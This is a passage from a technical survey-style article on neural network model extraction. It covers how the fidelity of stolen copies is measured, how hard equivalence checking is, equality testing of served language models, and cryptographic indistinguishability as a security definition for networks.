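| $\varepsilon$ at $\delta = 10^{-9}$ | $2^{4.8}$, about 28 | $2^{-26.4}$, about $1.1 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| $\varepsilon$ in the worst case ($\delta = 0$) | $2^{5.1}$, about 34 | $2^{-24.7}$, about $3.7 \times 10^{-8}$ |
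| Largest parameter error | $2^{-1.8}$, about 0.29 | $2^{-29.4}$, about $1.4 \times 10^{-9}$ |

The first row comes from the largest difference between the two networks' outputs on a billion random inputs. This is an estimate of the maximum over $S$, since a billion inputs can easily miss a region that makes up a billionth of $S$. The result shows only that, with 95 percent confidence, larger errors occur on at most three inputs in a billion.

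The worst-case row gives an upper bound on the error, calculated from the weights of both networks, so only someone who has the victim's weights can check it. The bound is about three times the largest error in the sample for the running example, and about 300 times for a 40-20-10-10-1 network, which has three hidden layers. Some of that gap may come from the bound being loose, and some from rare inputs that the sample missed.

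A small $\varepsilon$ also guarantees nearly identical labels. If the two outputs never differ by more than $\varepsilon$, the labels can differ only where the victim's output is within $\varepsilon$ (here 0.00000004) of zero. But nearly identical labels do not guarantee a small $\varepsilon$. When Jagielski and colleagues ran the earlier attack on MNIST classifiers of about this size, the copies gave the victim's label on 99.98 percent of the test images. That attack would have been enough for an attacker who wants labels, despite raw-output errors of about 28 on the network that Carlini and colleagues tested.

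### Parameter error and output error

Small errors in the parameters can grow through the layers. For example, a network might have one input and three hidden layers of one neuron each, where every neuron and the output multiply what they receive by 10 and subtract 9. At $x = 1$, every neuron passes on 1 and the output is 1. If the copy's only error is a first bias of −8.999 instead of −9, its three neurons pass on 1.001, 1.01 and 1.1, and its output is 2, so an error of 0.001 in one parameter causes an error of 1 in the output.

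The same reasoning gives a bound for any ReLU network. Let $A_i$ and $b_i$ be the victim's weights and biases in layer $i$, $\tilde{A}_i$ and $\tilde{b}_i$ the copy's after matching the neurons and their scales, and $h_{i-1}$ the victim's input to the layer. The error $e_i$ leaving the layer then satisfies

$$e_i \le \|\tilde{A}_i\|\, e_{i-1} + \|\tilde{A}_i - A_i\|\, \|h_{i-1}\| + \|\tilde{b}_i - b_i\|.$$

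The double bars around a weight table denote the largest factor by which the table can stretch a list of numbers. The first term is the earlier error, magnified by the copy's weights, and the other two are the new errors made in this layer. ReLU doesn't increase the error, because it never moves two numbers further apart. Carlini and colleagues print a shorter formula, which multiplies the earlier error by the error in the weights instead of by the weights. This is probably a misprint, but anyone who reuses the method needs the full version.

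An error in one parameter can also cause errors in others. Jagielski and colleagues found that their attack misjudged about one slope in 10,000, which left one incoming weight clearly wrong. The wrong weight alone would do little harm, but the attack calculates the neuron's bias from its weights, so the bias is wrong too. The wrong bias affects the neuron even on images where the wrong weight multiplies a black pixel. In their worst case, a copy with 128 neurons agreed with the victim on only 80 percent of labels. They kept the recovered first-layer weights, adjusted the biases and the last layer by training, and raised the agreement to 99.75 percent.

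A large parameter error, however, doesn't show that the copy is bad. Putting both networks into a standard form removes differences in scale and order, but not in the weights of dead neurons. Carlini and colleagues found copies whose outputs stayed within $2^{-45}$ of the victim's on a billion random inputs, although their program could not match up the weights. They suspected that ReLU networks have more equivalences than scaling and permutation. Later work on hidden symmetries supports this, though the simple matching program may also have failed for other reasons. An assessor can therefore use a small parameter error as evidence that the copy is close, but needs to compare outputs before concluding that it is not.

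### A free scale for hard labels

For hard labels, Chen and colleagues added their free output scale to $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-functional equivalence as well. Two networks satisfy their version if there is a fixed constant $r > 0$ for which

$$\Pr_{x \in S}\big[\,|g(x) - r f(x)| \le \varepsilon\,\big] \ge 1 - \delta.$$

Taken literally, this criterion is too easy to satisfy. Suppose the victim's output has absolute value at most 100 on $S$, and the copy returns zero on every input. With $r = \varepsilon/100$, the difference $|0 - r f(x)|$ is at most $\varepsilon$, so this useless copy passes for every positive $\varepsilon$, even with $\delta = 0$.

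Chen and colleagues don't exploit this loophole in their results, because the victim's parameters determine the constant in their attacks. An assessor can close it by measuring the error in the victim's units, as $|g(x)/r - f(x)|$. The copy that always returns zero then has an error of $|f(x)|$.

### A test of copy against original

Closeness can also be measured with a test called a decision game. Someone tosses a coin to choose whether to connect the victim or the copy to an interface. A tester who has studied both networks sends $q$ inputs, looks at the answers, and has to say which network is connected. A random guess is right half the time.

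If the tester picks $q$ inputs at random from $S$, each has at most a $\delta$ chance of exposing a difference above $\varepsilon$, so the chance that any of them does is at most $q\delta$. With $\delta = 10^{-9}$ and a million inputs, this bound is 0.1 percent. A tester who guesses whenever no such difference turns up is right at most 50.05 percent of the time, and would need at least 690 million inputs for an even chance of seeing one.

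This calculation ignores differences smaller than $\varepsilon$, which a tester may well notice. An error of $10^{-8}$ is visible in a 64-bit output, so a tester who has both networks can calculate both answers in advance and needs only one query to tell the networks apart. Rounding the outputs to four decimal places doesn't always hide the error, because the two answers will sometimes fall on either side of a rounding boundary. With an error of $1.1 \times 10^{-8}$, this could happen on about one input in 9,000. To measure what an owner cares about, the test must count only differences above $\varepsilon$.

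$\delta$ does not limit how often a tester who chooses the inputs can find a difference. Jagielski and colleagues describe a network with two hidden layers that returns zero unless a few chosen pixels have particular values. With four such pixels and 256 shades of grey, about one image in 4.3 billion gets a nonzero answer. A copy that always returns zero is $(0, 10^{-9})$-equivalent to this network. A million random images would reveal the difference with a probability of about 0.02 percent, while a tester who knows the four values needs only one image.

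Against such a tester, an owner or assessor can rely only on a worst-case bound. That raises the question of how hard it is to find the input on which two networks differ most, even when all their weights are known.

### How hard it is to check equivalence

For the running example, exact equivalence over all real inputs is easy to check. The difference $f - g$ is a network with one hidden layer, of 256 neurons if the copy also has 128. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) gives a fast way to decide whether such a network has any bends. The assessor groups the neurons that switch on the same surface and adds up the changes in slope within each group. If the changes cancel in every group, $f - g$ is a linear function plus a constant, and the assessor then checks that this function is zero.

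Deciding whether two networks are equivalent becomes coNP-complete with two or more hidden layers, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. Stargalla and colleagues prove this by translating a logical formula into a network that returns a positive number only near the inputs of zeros and ones that make the formula true. The network is equivalent to one that always returns zero exactly when no input satisfies the formula, and deciding whether any input does is a standard hard problem.

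Restricting the inputs can make even a very small network hard to check. Jagielski and colleagues use a network with a single hidden layer of three neurons, and allow only black or white pixels. All three neurons have the same incoming weights $v_1, v_2, \ldots$, so each receives the sum of the weights of the white pixels. The biases and outgoing weights make the output zero unless this sum equals a target $T$. With weights 3, 5 and 9 and a target of 10, no choice of pixels reaches the target, so the network always returns zero. With weights 3, 5 and 7, the first and third pixels together give 10, and the output is non-zero. For 784 pixels there are $2^{784}$ choices, and finding one that reaches a given target is the subset sum problem, which is NP-hard. If the pixels could take any real value, finding an input with a non-zero output would be trivial.

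Exact equivalence is the wrong test for a copy with rounding errors, because such a copy will always fail it. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) shows that deciding whether two ReLU networks stay within $\varepsilon$ of each other on a set of inputs is coNP-complete. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) prove in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* that checking a limit on the output over a region of inputs is coNP-hard even with one hidden layer and one output, as in the running example. Checking whether two networks agree on labels is no easier in general. According to *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024), finding an input on which two networks give different top labels is NP-complete.

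These theorems concern the worst case over all networks, and a particular pair may be much easier to compare. Carlini and colleagues could calculate the largest difference almost exactly for small networks by giving a solver one yes-or-no variable per neuron, but the work grows exponentially with the number of neurons. For larger networks they computed only upper bounds. The hard cases are those in which the assessor can find neither a small upper bound, which would show that the copy is close, nor an input on which the outputs differ greatly, which would show that it is not.

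### Label agreement and the retraining baseline

Most research on copying classifiers uses simpler measures. *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) lists the measures used in 44 papers on stealing image classifiers by training a substitute. Of these papers, 26 report only the copy's accuracy on the task, 6 report only its agreement with the victim's labels, and 12 report both.

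An agreement of 93 percent has to be compared with a baseline. Two classifiers that are each right on 90 percent of images must both be right, and so agree, on at least 80 percent, even if neither is a copy of the other. Jagielski and colleagues measured a more demanding baseline. They gave the attacker the victim's training data and procedure, trained ten copies on pictures of clothing, and counted how often the copies gave the victim's label. In one version, the copies used the victim's random starting weights and order of examples, and in another they used different ones.

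| Inputs | Same random choices | Different random choices |
|---|---|---|
| Test images | 93.7% | 93.4% |
| Adversarial examples | 73.6% | 67.1% |
| Uniformly random pixels | 65.7% | 60.2% |

The networks were about 90 percent accurate. Even with the same data, starting weights and order of examples, training produced different functions, because the graphics processor does not always add numbers in the same order. Jagielski and Papernot (2020) conclude in *In Model Extraction, Don’t Just Ask ‘How?’* that an attacker who relies on training can't reach high fidelity even with complete knowledge of the owner's setup. That is too strong as a general rule, since an attacker with this knowledge and hardware that repeats the calculations exactly would reproduce the victim, though few attackers will be in that position.

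The baseline is the agreement an attacker can get from the training data without copying anything specific to the victim. For these clothing classifiers, a copy that agrees with the victim on 93 percent of test images is no closer to it than a second network trained by the owner would be. An assessor has to measure the baseline for each task and each kind of input, because copies that look nearly interchangeable on ordinary images disagree on more than a third of random ones. Nearly all of the 90 networks that Jagielski and colleagues trained gave the victim's label on the more typical half of the test images, so they disagreed with it mostly on the unusual ones.

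Sharing the victim's mistakes is a better sign of copying than sharing its correct answers, which any good classifier will also give. Oliynyk and colleagues define joint accuracy as the share of images on which victim and copy are both right. Subtracting it from the agreement leaves the share on which both make the same mistake. In 180 attack configurations against each of three victims, they found that copies reproduce the victim's correct labels much better than its mistakes. A more accurate victim is therefore easier to copy with high agreement, because fewer of its labels are mistakes.

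The house-number classifier mentioned earlier and its copy agreed on 96.38 percent of the test images. Given how accurate each of them was, the copy must have repeated between a fifth and three-fifths of the victim's mistakes. An attacker who wants to exploit those mistakes would need to know where in that range the copy falls, which can't be determined from the agreement figure alone.

For an owner worried about evasion, the most direct measure is the share of adversarial examples made for the copy that also fool the victim. Jagielski and colleagues found that all of them did when the copy was made by recovering the victim's weights and then repaired by training. This held even for the largest MNIST network, where the copy and the victim gave the same label on 99.31 percent of test images. This measure also needs a baseline, because adversarial examples often fool unrelated networks too.

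### Testing whether two language models are the same

A language model usually picks each token, a word or part of a word, at random from a probability distribution, so the same model can give different answers to the same prompt. A tester therefore has to compare distributions of outputs rather than single outputs. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed such a test for customers who want to check whether a company serves the model it advertises.

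The tester collects answers to the same prompts from the service and from a trusted version of the model. The test then lines up pairs of answers and counts the positions at which they have the same token. If the two sources are the same model, answers from different sources match as often as answers from one source. If $P$ is the trusted distribution, $Q$ the other, and $k(y, y')$ the number of matches between two answers, the distance between the models is

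$$\mathbb{E}[k(P, P')] + \mathbb{E}[k(Q, Q')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(P, Q)],$$

averaged over the prompts. The first two terms are the average matches within each source, and the last is twice the average between them.

With 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, the test had a median probability of 77.4 percent of detecting models altered with coarser number formats or watermarks, and a false-alarm rate of at most 5 percent. It was much weaker at detecting a change from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. It detected additional training more than half the time after only 42 steps, even when that training was on computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, and 11 differed from the published weights. *DiFR* (2025) describes a later test by Zhu and co-authors, which checks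 how the service's tokens rank among those to which a local copy of the model assigns high probability.

The error rate is known when such a test finds a difference, but the models may still differ when it finds none. Gao and colleagues point out that their distance can be zero for two different distributions, because it is based only on matches position by position. The result also holds only for the prompts and the number of answers in the test, just as $\delta$ holds only for a particular way of drawing inputs.

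### Copies trained on outputs

The usual way to copy a large model is distillation, in which the attacker trains another model on the victim's answers. An equality test would almost certainly detect a difference between the copy and the original. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the test always distinguished models from different families, and a few dozen training steps were often enough to make a model distinguishable from its earlier version. But a detectable difference is weak evidence about whether the copy is useful. On a set of programming tasks, the distance between two services explained only about 39 percent of the variation in their accuracy gap.

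The copy may have a different architecture and size from the victim, in which case their parameters can't be matched up either. Researchers therefore judge such copies by how well they do the victim's tasks, which is also what a thief would want to know. This measure can overstate the attack's success, because it also counts what the copy learned elsewhere.

Jagielski and colleagues included a good baseline in their attack on an image classifier with 193 million parameters, which another team had trained on a billion Instagram images. They had the victim label 1.3 million public images and trained a new network on its answers. The copy's five best guesses included the right label for 94.3 percent of test images, against 97.2 percent for the victim. The same network trained on the images' public labels reached 93.7 percent, so the attack added 0.6 percentage points. For a language model, the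 corresponding baseline is the attacker's model before it trained on the victim's answers. A better baseline is that model after the same amount of training on answers from another source.

A parameter count can show that an attack of this kind did not recover the weights. The copy did almost as well when the victim returned only its five best labels and their scores. Even at 32 bits per score, those answers contained at most 270 million bits, about 4 percent of what it takes to store the victim's parameters at the same precision. The same calculation works for language models. Suppose someone has collected ten million answers of 1,000 tokens each from a model with 100 billion parameters. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, as in Llama 3, each token contains at most 17 bits, so the answers contain at most 170 billion bits. If the parameters have about 10.5 bits of entropy each, that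 is at most a sixth of what exact recovery would need.

The owner can't conclude from this that the collection was harmless. How much a copy gains from the answers depends on what they cover, what the attacker's model could already do, and how hard the task is. In 2023, Oliynyk and colleagues recommended dividing the number of queries by the number of parameters in the victim model. They now divide it by the number of examples in the victim's training set, arguing that the difficulty of copying a classifier by training depends more on the complexity of its task than on the complexity of the network.

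## Defining security as indistinguishability from a random function

A thief can profit from a copy without recovering any of the victim's parameters. Cryptographers met the same difficulty with ciphers. For a long time they judged a cipher only by how hard it was to find the key from examples of inputs and outputs. Bellare and Rogaway, in *Pseudorandom Functions*, show what is wrong with this by describing a cipher that ignores its key:

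$$E_K(x) = x$$

This cipher transmits every message unencrypted, yet no cipher can protect its key better. The outputs contain no information about $K$, so an attacker's chance of guessing a $k$-bit key is exactly $2^{-k}$, after any number of queries and any amount of computing.

Adding further conditions does not solve the problem. The course slides *Pseudo-Random Functions* reject the approach of listing requirements, starting with the key being hard to find and a message being hard to recover from its encryption. A cipher that encrypts the first half of each message well and leaves the second half unencrypted would meet both requirements, because nobody could recover a whole message, but anyone could read the second half.

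Neural networks can have the same defect. Suppose the owner of the running example adds a 129th hidden neuron with incoming weights of zero, a random negative bias and a random outgoing weight. The neuron is dead, so an attacker can only guess the two random numbers, which contain about 127 secret bits. The owner could then truthfully claim that recovering all the parameters is about as hard as guessing the key of a 128-bit cipher. But a copy without that neuron gives the same output on every input, and the 2020 attack copied the other 128 neurons in less than an hour.

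If the service accepts only pixel values between 0 and 1, the dead neuron's 784 incoming weights can all be negative instead of zero. The neuron then holds about 49,500 secret bits, but the network is still no harder to copy.

### The game

Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali (1986), in *How to Construct Random Functions*, defined security by comparing the function under attack with an ideal one, a random function, rather than by listing what an attacker must not learn. A random function gives an independent, uniformly random answer to each new input and repeats its answer when an input recurs. They likened the comparison to Turing's test for intelligence, in which an examiner sees only answers and must decide what produced them.

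The game needs a public rule $F$ and a secret key $K$, which together define a function $F_K$. It has four steps:

1. A referee tosses a coin in secret. On heads, the referee draws a random key $K$ and connects $F_K$ to the oracle. On tails, the referee connects a random function with the same possible inputs and outputs.
2. A tester, who knows $F$ but not $K$, sends up to $q$ inputs and can use each answer in choosing the next input.
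3. The tester analyses the answers, within a limit of $t$ computing steps for the whole game.
4. The tester guesses whether the oracle holds the keyed function or the random one.

The referee can draw an answer each time a new input arrives and record it in a table, rather than writing down the whole random function in advance.

The tester's advantage is

$$\text{Adv} = \Pr[\text{guesses keyed} \mid \text{keyed}] - \Pr[\text{guesses keyed} \mid \text{random}].$$

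A tester who is right with probability $p$ overall has an advantage of $2p - 1$, so random guessing gives an advantage of 0 and always being right gives an advantage of 1. The bit-security formula for decision games uses the square of this advantage.

Bogdanov and Rosen, in *Pseudorandom Functions*, a survey of the subject, call a family of functions $(t, q, \varepsilon)$-pseudorandom if no tester within the limits $t$ and $q$ has an advantage above $\varepsilon$. Here $\varepsilon$ is a probability, not an error in a network's output. Bellare and Rogaway deliberately set no threshold for calling a family secure, because an attacker with enough resources could break any modern cipher. For AES with a 128-bit key, they suggest assuming that

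$$\text{Adv} \le c\,\frac{t/T}{2^{128}} + \frac{q^2}{2^{128}},$$

where $T$ is the time for one encryption and $c$ is a constant. The first term reflects an exhaustive search for the key. The second arises because a cipher never encrypts two blocks to the same result, while a random function sometimes gives two inputs the same answer. A tester with time for $2^{80}$ encryptions and a budget of $2^{40}$ queries would have an advantage of about $2^{-47}$ if $c$ is close to 1. This is a conjecture, and Bellare and Rogaway stress that nobody can prove it for a particular cipher.

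The time limit is essential because a tester with unlimited time could try every key against the answers, and would almost always win once there were more bits of answers than bits of key. A pseudorandom function is therefore far from random statistically, and looks random only to someone who can't search all the keys.

Bellare and Rogaway also warn that "random" describes how the referee chose the function. A random choice is as likely to produce the constant function as any other function, so it makes no sense to ask whether one fixed function is random. For a neural network, the probability of each key $\theta$ depends on how the owner trains the network.

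A long key does not guarantee a low advantage. For example, suppose the key is a 128-by-128 table of bits, and $F_K(x)$ is the table multiplied by a 128-bit input $x$, with each sum replaced by 0 if even and 1 if odd. The key is 16,384 bits long, but every key maps the all-zero input to the all-zero output, which a random function does with probability only $2^{-128}$. One query therefore gives an advantage of $1 - 2^{-128}$. Recovering the key takes 128 queries, each of which returns one column of the table. This function is analogous to a network without hidden layers.

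### Three notions in order of strength

Predicting an answer is a third task, between finding the key and noticing something non-random. Goldreich and colleagues open their paper with a challenge from Alan Turing. He set up a small program on a Manchester computer that returned one sixteen-digit number when given another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its answers to predict the answer for an untried number.

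Naor and Reingold, in *From Unpredictability to Indistinguishability*, turn such a challenge into a definition. The attacker queries the function on inputs of their choice, then picks a new input and guesses its value. A function family is unpredictable if every efficient attacker has a negligible chance of guessing correctly. If there are only $N$ possible answers, blind guessing succeeds with probability $1/N$, so the attacker's improvement over $1/N$ must be negligible instead.

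Pseudorandomness is the strongest of the three properties, and resistance to key recovery is the weakest:

$$\text{pseudorandom} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{unpredictable} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{key hard to recover}$$

To prove that a pseudorandom function is unpredictable, suppose an attacker can correctly predict its value at a new input with probability $p$. A tester can run this attacker as a subroutine, pass its queries to the oracle, and check its prediction by querying the oracle at the new input. The tester guesses "keyed" if the prediction is right. The prediction is right with probability $p$ for the keyed function but only $1/N$ for a random one, so the tester's advantage is $p - 1/N$. If no tester has a noticeable advantage, $p$ can't be noticeably above $1/N$.

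An unpredictable function also protects its key, because anyone who finds the key can calculate the value at any new input. Bellare and Rogaway go directly from pseudorandomness to key recovery with the same kind of argument, and show that

$$\Pr[\text{key recovered in } q \text{ queries}] \le \text{Adv} + \frac{1}{N},$$

where Adv belongs to a tester who makes one more query and one more evaluation of $F$. At least one input must remain that the attacker has not tried, since the tester needs it to check the recovered key. With ten possible answers the term $1/N$ is a large 10 percent, but checking the key on 20 new inputs instead of one reduces it to $10^{-20}$.

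Neither implication holds in reverse. The function that returns its input unchanged never reveals its key, but anyone can predict its value everywhere. For an unpredictable function that isn't pseudorandom, Naor and Reingold take an unpredictable function $g_K$ and attach its value to the input:

$$F_K(x) = x \,\|\, g_K(x)$$

Suppose $F_K(x) = x \,\|\, g_K(x)$, where the bars mean that one string follows the other. Predicting $F_K$ at a new input requires predicting $g_K$ there, which is infeasible. But a tester needs only one query to see that the output begins with the input. With 128-bit inputs, a random function would do this with probability $2^{-128}$.

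Unpredictability is enough for authentication but can be too weak for encryption. A sender can authenticate a message $m$ by attaching the tag $F_K(m)$, which a forger can't predict without the key. A common way to encrypt $m$ is to pick a random $r$ and send it along with $F_K(r) \oplus m$, where $\oplus$ flips the bits of $m$ wherever $F_K(r)$ has a 1. If $F_K(r)$ begins with $r$, which is public, an eavesdropper can undo the flips in the first part of the message and read it without the key.

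Goldreich and colleagues describe another game that shows exactly how much stronger pseudorandomness is than unpredictability. After making queries, the attacker chooses a new input, sees the true value and a random one in random order, and has to say which is true. They prove that a family is pseudorandom exactly when no efficient attacker can do noticeably better than a coin toss. The attacker must therefore be unable to recognise the right answer, not just unable to produce it. With $x \,\|\, g_K(x)$, an attacker can't produce the answer but can recognise it because it starts with $x$.

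When only a few answers are possible, an attacker who can tell the keyed function from a random one can also predict its answers. Suppose a tester has advantage $a$ after $q$ queries. If the true answers are replaced with random ones, one query at a time, the tester's probability of guessing "keyed" changes by $a$ in total, or $a/q$ per replacement on average. A predictor can use this by choosing one of the queries at random and giving the tester random answers to that query and all later ones. If the tester then guesses "keyed", the predictor keeps the random answer to the chosen query as its prediction. Otherwise it picks a new answer at random. With $N$ possible answers, this improves on blind guessing by $a/(qN)$.

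With ten labels, 40 queries and an advantage close to 1, the improvement is 1/400, which is small but not negligible. With $2^{64}$ possible answers, it is negligible. Unpredictability therefore implies pseudorandomness when the number of possible answers is small, as Naor and Reingold note. So the two notions are equivalent for hard labels but can differ for raw outputs.

The ordering also holds only if the attacker has the same access in each case. Naor and Reingold give the example of a function with two secret, non-overlapping sets of input positions, $A$ and $B$. It returns the parity of the bits in $A$, flipped if most of the bits in $B$ are 1. Researchers believe that, for suitably small sets, telling this function from a random one using only randomly chosen inputs would take profoundly new ideas. An attacker who chooses the inputs can easily recover both sets. So evidence that a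 network resists an attacker who only watches ordinary customers' queries is not evidence that it resists one who chooses the inputs.

### Playing the game with a trained network

Suppose that the oracle holds either the running example or a random function, and that it returns numbers between −100 and 100, rounded to six decimal places. The tester picks an input $x$ and a small step $v$, sends $x - v$, $x$ and $x + v$, and calculates the second difference:

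$$f(x+v) - 2f(x) + f(x-v)$$

If no neuron switches between the three inputs, $f$ is linear there, so its second difference is zero except for a rounding error of at most 0.000002. A random function has about 200 million possible answers to each query, so its second difference is this small only about once in 80 million attempts.

The advantage thus depends almost entirely on how often a neuron switches between the outer inputs. If each of the 128 neurons has a 1 in 10,000 chance of switching, the chance that at least one switches is at most 1.3 percent, and three queries give an advantage of at least 0.98. The tester can raise the advantage by taking a smaller step.

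Replacing ReLU with a smooth activation function would not help the owner. Any network whose output changes gradually gives nearly equal outputs for two inputs that are close enough, whereas a random function does so only by coincidence.

Returning only hard labels does not make a network much harder to distinguish from a random function either. Against a classifier with ten classes, a tester can use 40 queries to send 20 pairs of images, where the two images in a pair differ only in that one pixel is a single shade lighter. A random function gives both images in a pair the same label with probability 1/10, so all 20 pairs agree with probability $10^{-20}$. If a trained network gives matching labels to 99.9 percent of such pairs, all 20 agree at least 98 percent of the time. With only two classes, a random function passes with probability $2^{-20}$, about one in a million, and the tester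 would need 67 pairs to bring that below $10^{-20}$.

A service could refuse nearly identical inputs, but the tester can also use images whose correct labels are known. A random function with ten labels gets at least 10 out of 20 digits right about 7 times in a million, while a classifier with 97 percent accuracy almost always does. No training method can stop this test from distinguishing the network from a random function and still produce a useful classifier. A network that generalises labels new images according to what they show, and someone who knows the task can check those labels. If the labels looked random to every efficient tester, the network's accuracy on those digits would be about 10 percent.

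### What passing and failing imply

If a network did pass the game, the owner could rule out extraction through the oracle. Bogdanov and Rosen observe that any method that learns a function from examples also distinguishes it from a random one, because a learner can predict well only if the function has some regularity.

The argument also applies to approximate copies. Suppose an attack makes $q$ queries to a ten-class victim and produces a copy that agrees with it on 90 percent of random inputs. The tester can run the attack on the oracle, send 20 new random inputs, and guess "keyed" if the copy gets at least 10 of the labels right. The tester is then almost always correct when the oracle is the victim, and wrong about 7 times in a million when it is a random function. So if no tester with $q + 20$ queries and slightly more computing time has a noticeable advantage, nobody can carry out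 such an attack with $q$ queries. Even a copy that agrees on only 15 percent of inputs would let the tester distinguish the two, since about a thousand new inputs would be enough to separate that rate from the 10 percent expected by chance.

Failing the game is almost no evidence that a network is easy to extract. Distinguishing the running example from a random function takes three queries, whereas copying it took Carlini and colleagues about three million. The three queries reveal only how one linear piece behaves along one line. The same test would work on a network with a million times as many neurons, using a smaller step between queries, and would reveal equally little about it.

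Neural networks can compute pseudorandom functions, so the owner could attach one to a digit classifier and have each query return the ordinary score along with $F_K(x)$ for the same image. A tester could immediately tell this network from a random function by its score, but no efficient attacker could produce a functionally equivalent copy, because that would require predicting $F_K$. A network that returns the same constant for every input fails the game just as quickly, although an attacker can copy it with one query. One condition for a useful measure is that it ranks networks by how hard they are to extract. The tester's advantage doesn't meet this condition, because it is close to 1 for all three networks.

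Goldreich and colleagues prove that some functions with a hidden key are quick to compute but infeasible to infer from their answers, provided that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. This holds even under conditions they compare to those in physics, where researchers can choose their experiments, expect the laws to be simple, and are content with approximate laws. Finding some regularity in a network therefore doesn't establish that the rest of it can be learned.

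The definition is too strong for networks because cryptographers designed it as a single property that would make every natural use of a cipher safe. Goldreich and colleagues recommend designing a protocol with a truly random function, proving it secure, and then substituting a pseudorandom one. The proof still holds after the substitution only if nobody can tell the two functions apart, so Bellare and Rogaway advise replacing any cipher that fails the game, even if its key remains safe. The owner of a digit classifier doesn't rely on such a proof and wants the labels to be predictable to anyone who can read digits.

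### Parameters or behaviour

Carlini and colleagues have good reason to count only attacks that reveal parameters, because the three-query test gives an attacker nothing to sell or to use in planning another attack. But an attacker who recovers nearly all the parameters precisely can usually predict the victim's behaviour, even on inputs that nobody has tried.

But Carlini and colleagues' criterion has the same weakness that led cryptographers to abandon key recovery. Bogdanov and Rosen point out that a system's behaviour may not determine its key, so an attacker can break the system without finding the whole key. The dead neuron in the enlarged running example illustrates this. An attacker can also steal behaviour without finding any parameters, as Jagielski and colleagues did when they trained their copy of the house-number classifier. In practice, Carlini and colleagues measure success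 mainly by $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-functional equivalence, which is less strict than their criterion.

One compromise is to require that the model's output at a new input be unpredictable, which ignores parameters that have no effect on behaviour. A useful classifier fails this test too, because people can predict many of its answers from their own knowledge of the task. Someone who read every house number correctly would match the house-number classifier on 97.4 percent of test images without querying it, slightly more often than its trained copy did.

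## Networks that are provably hard or provably easy to extract

A lower bound on the difficulty of extraction requires a proof that covers every possible attack. Such proofs exist for some ReLU networks, and others are provably easy to extract.

### A network that is zero almost everywhere

To build a network that returns zero unless a few chosen pixels have particular values, Jagielski and colleagues start from tents, each of which is a function of one pixel and uses three hidden neurons:

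$$T(x) = \frac{2}{b-a}\Big[\max(0,\,x-a) - 2\max\big(0,\,x-\tfrac{a+b}{2}\big) + \max(0,\,x-b)\Big]$$

A tent is zero up to $a$, rises to 1 halfway between $a$ and $b$, and is zero again from $b$ onwards. The factor in their proof is $1/(b-a)$, probably by mistake, since with tents half as high the finished network would be zero everywhere for two or more pixels. One neuron in a second hidden layer combines the tents of $k$ pixels:

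$$f(x) = \max\big(0,\; T_1(x_1) + \cdots + T_k(x_k) - (k-1)\big)$$

Each tent is at most 1, so if any tent is zero, the sum is at most $k-1$ and the output is zero. The output can therefore be non-zero only inside a box, where each of the $k$ pixels lies in its own interval.

Suppose each pixel has $p$ possible shades. The owner can divide the range of each of the $k$ chosen pixels into $p$ intervals, which gives $p^k$ boxes that don't overlap, and secretly pick one box. Each query that returns zero rules out at most one box, because no input lies in two boxes. The attacker therefore needs on the order of $p^k$ queries. With 16 chosen pixels and 256 shades, that is $2^{128}$ queries, although the network has only 49 hidden neurons.

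This bound doesn't rest on any unproven assumption. Extra computing power won't help the attacker, because a long run of zeros contains almost no information. Sending values between the shades or outside the pixel range won't help either, because every such input still lies in at most one box.

But an attacker who only wants a low average error needs no queries. A copy that always returns zero is wrong only inside the box, where its error is at most 1. The box contains at most a fraction $p^{-k}$ of uniformly random images, so for 16 pixels the mean squared error is at most $2^{-128}$. The theorem therefore guarantees protection only against functionally equivalent copies.

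### A network that hides a pseudorandom function

To rule out approximate copies as well, the network has to be unpredictable on most inputs. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022) prove in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* that such networks exist if there are pseudorandom functions that small ReLU networks can compute.

Suppose that ReLU networks with $L$ hidden layers can compute a pseudorandom function from $d$ bits to one bit, and that their size is polynomial in $d$. Then no efficient attacker can learn ReLU networks of polynomial size with $L+2$ hidden layers, even by choosing the inputs and seeing the raw outputs. To learn a network $F$ here means to produce any function $h$, whether or not it is a neural network, such that

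$$\mathbb{E}\big[(h(z) - F(z))^2\big] \le \tfrac{1}{16},$$

where the entries of $z$ are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This is a low standard for a copy. If the outputs are 0 and 1 equally often, always answering 1/2 already gives an error of 1/4.

For inputs made of bits, Valiant argued in 1984 that a learner able to predict a pseudorandom function could also be used to tell that function from a random one.

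An attacker who can send real numbers may be far more powerful than one who can send only bits. In his talk *Deep Neural Cryptography*, Shamir illustrates this with the network $\max(0,\; x_1 - x_2 + x_3 - 1)$. It returns 1 when the input bits are 1, 0, 1, and it returns 0 for the other seven combinations. With $n$ bits, an attacker who can send only bits needs on the order of $2^n$ queries to find the special combination. But the function keeps growing beyond that combination, so an attacker who can send any real numbers needs only $n$ queries. For 128 bits, the number of queries falls from about $2^{128}$ to 128. The box network avoids this weakness because its tents come back down to zero.

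A proof about bits therefore establishes little about a network that accepts real numbers, so Chen, Gollakota and colleagues used a construction by Daniely and Vardi to extend the proof to real inputs. Let $f$ be the network that computes the pseudorandom function. No ReLU network can extend $f$ exactly in the obvious way, which is to turn each real input into a bit, 1 if it is positive and 0 otherwise, and then apply $f$. The conversion jumps at zero, and ReLU networks are continuous.

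The construction replaces the jump with a ramp $N_1(t)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $t$ goes from $-\delta$ to $\delta$. It also uses a penalty $N_2(t)$, which is 1 when $t$ is within $\delta$ of zero and falls to 0 at a distance of $2\delta$. The new network is

$$F(z) = \max\Big(0,\; f(N_1(z)) - \sum_j N_2(z_j)\Big).$$

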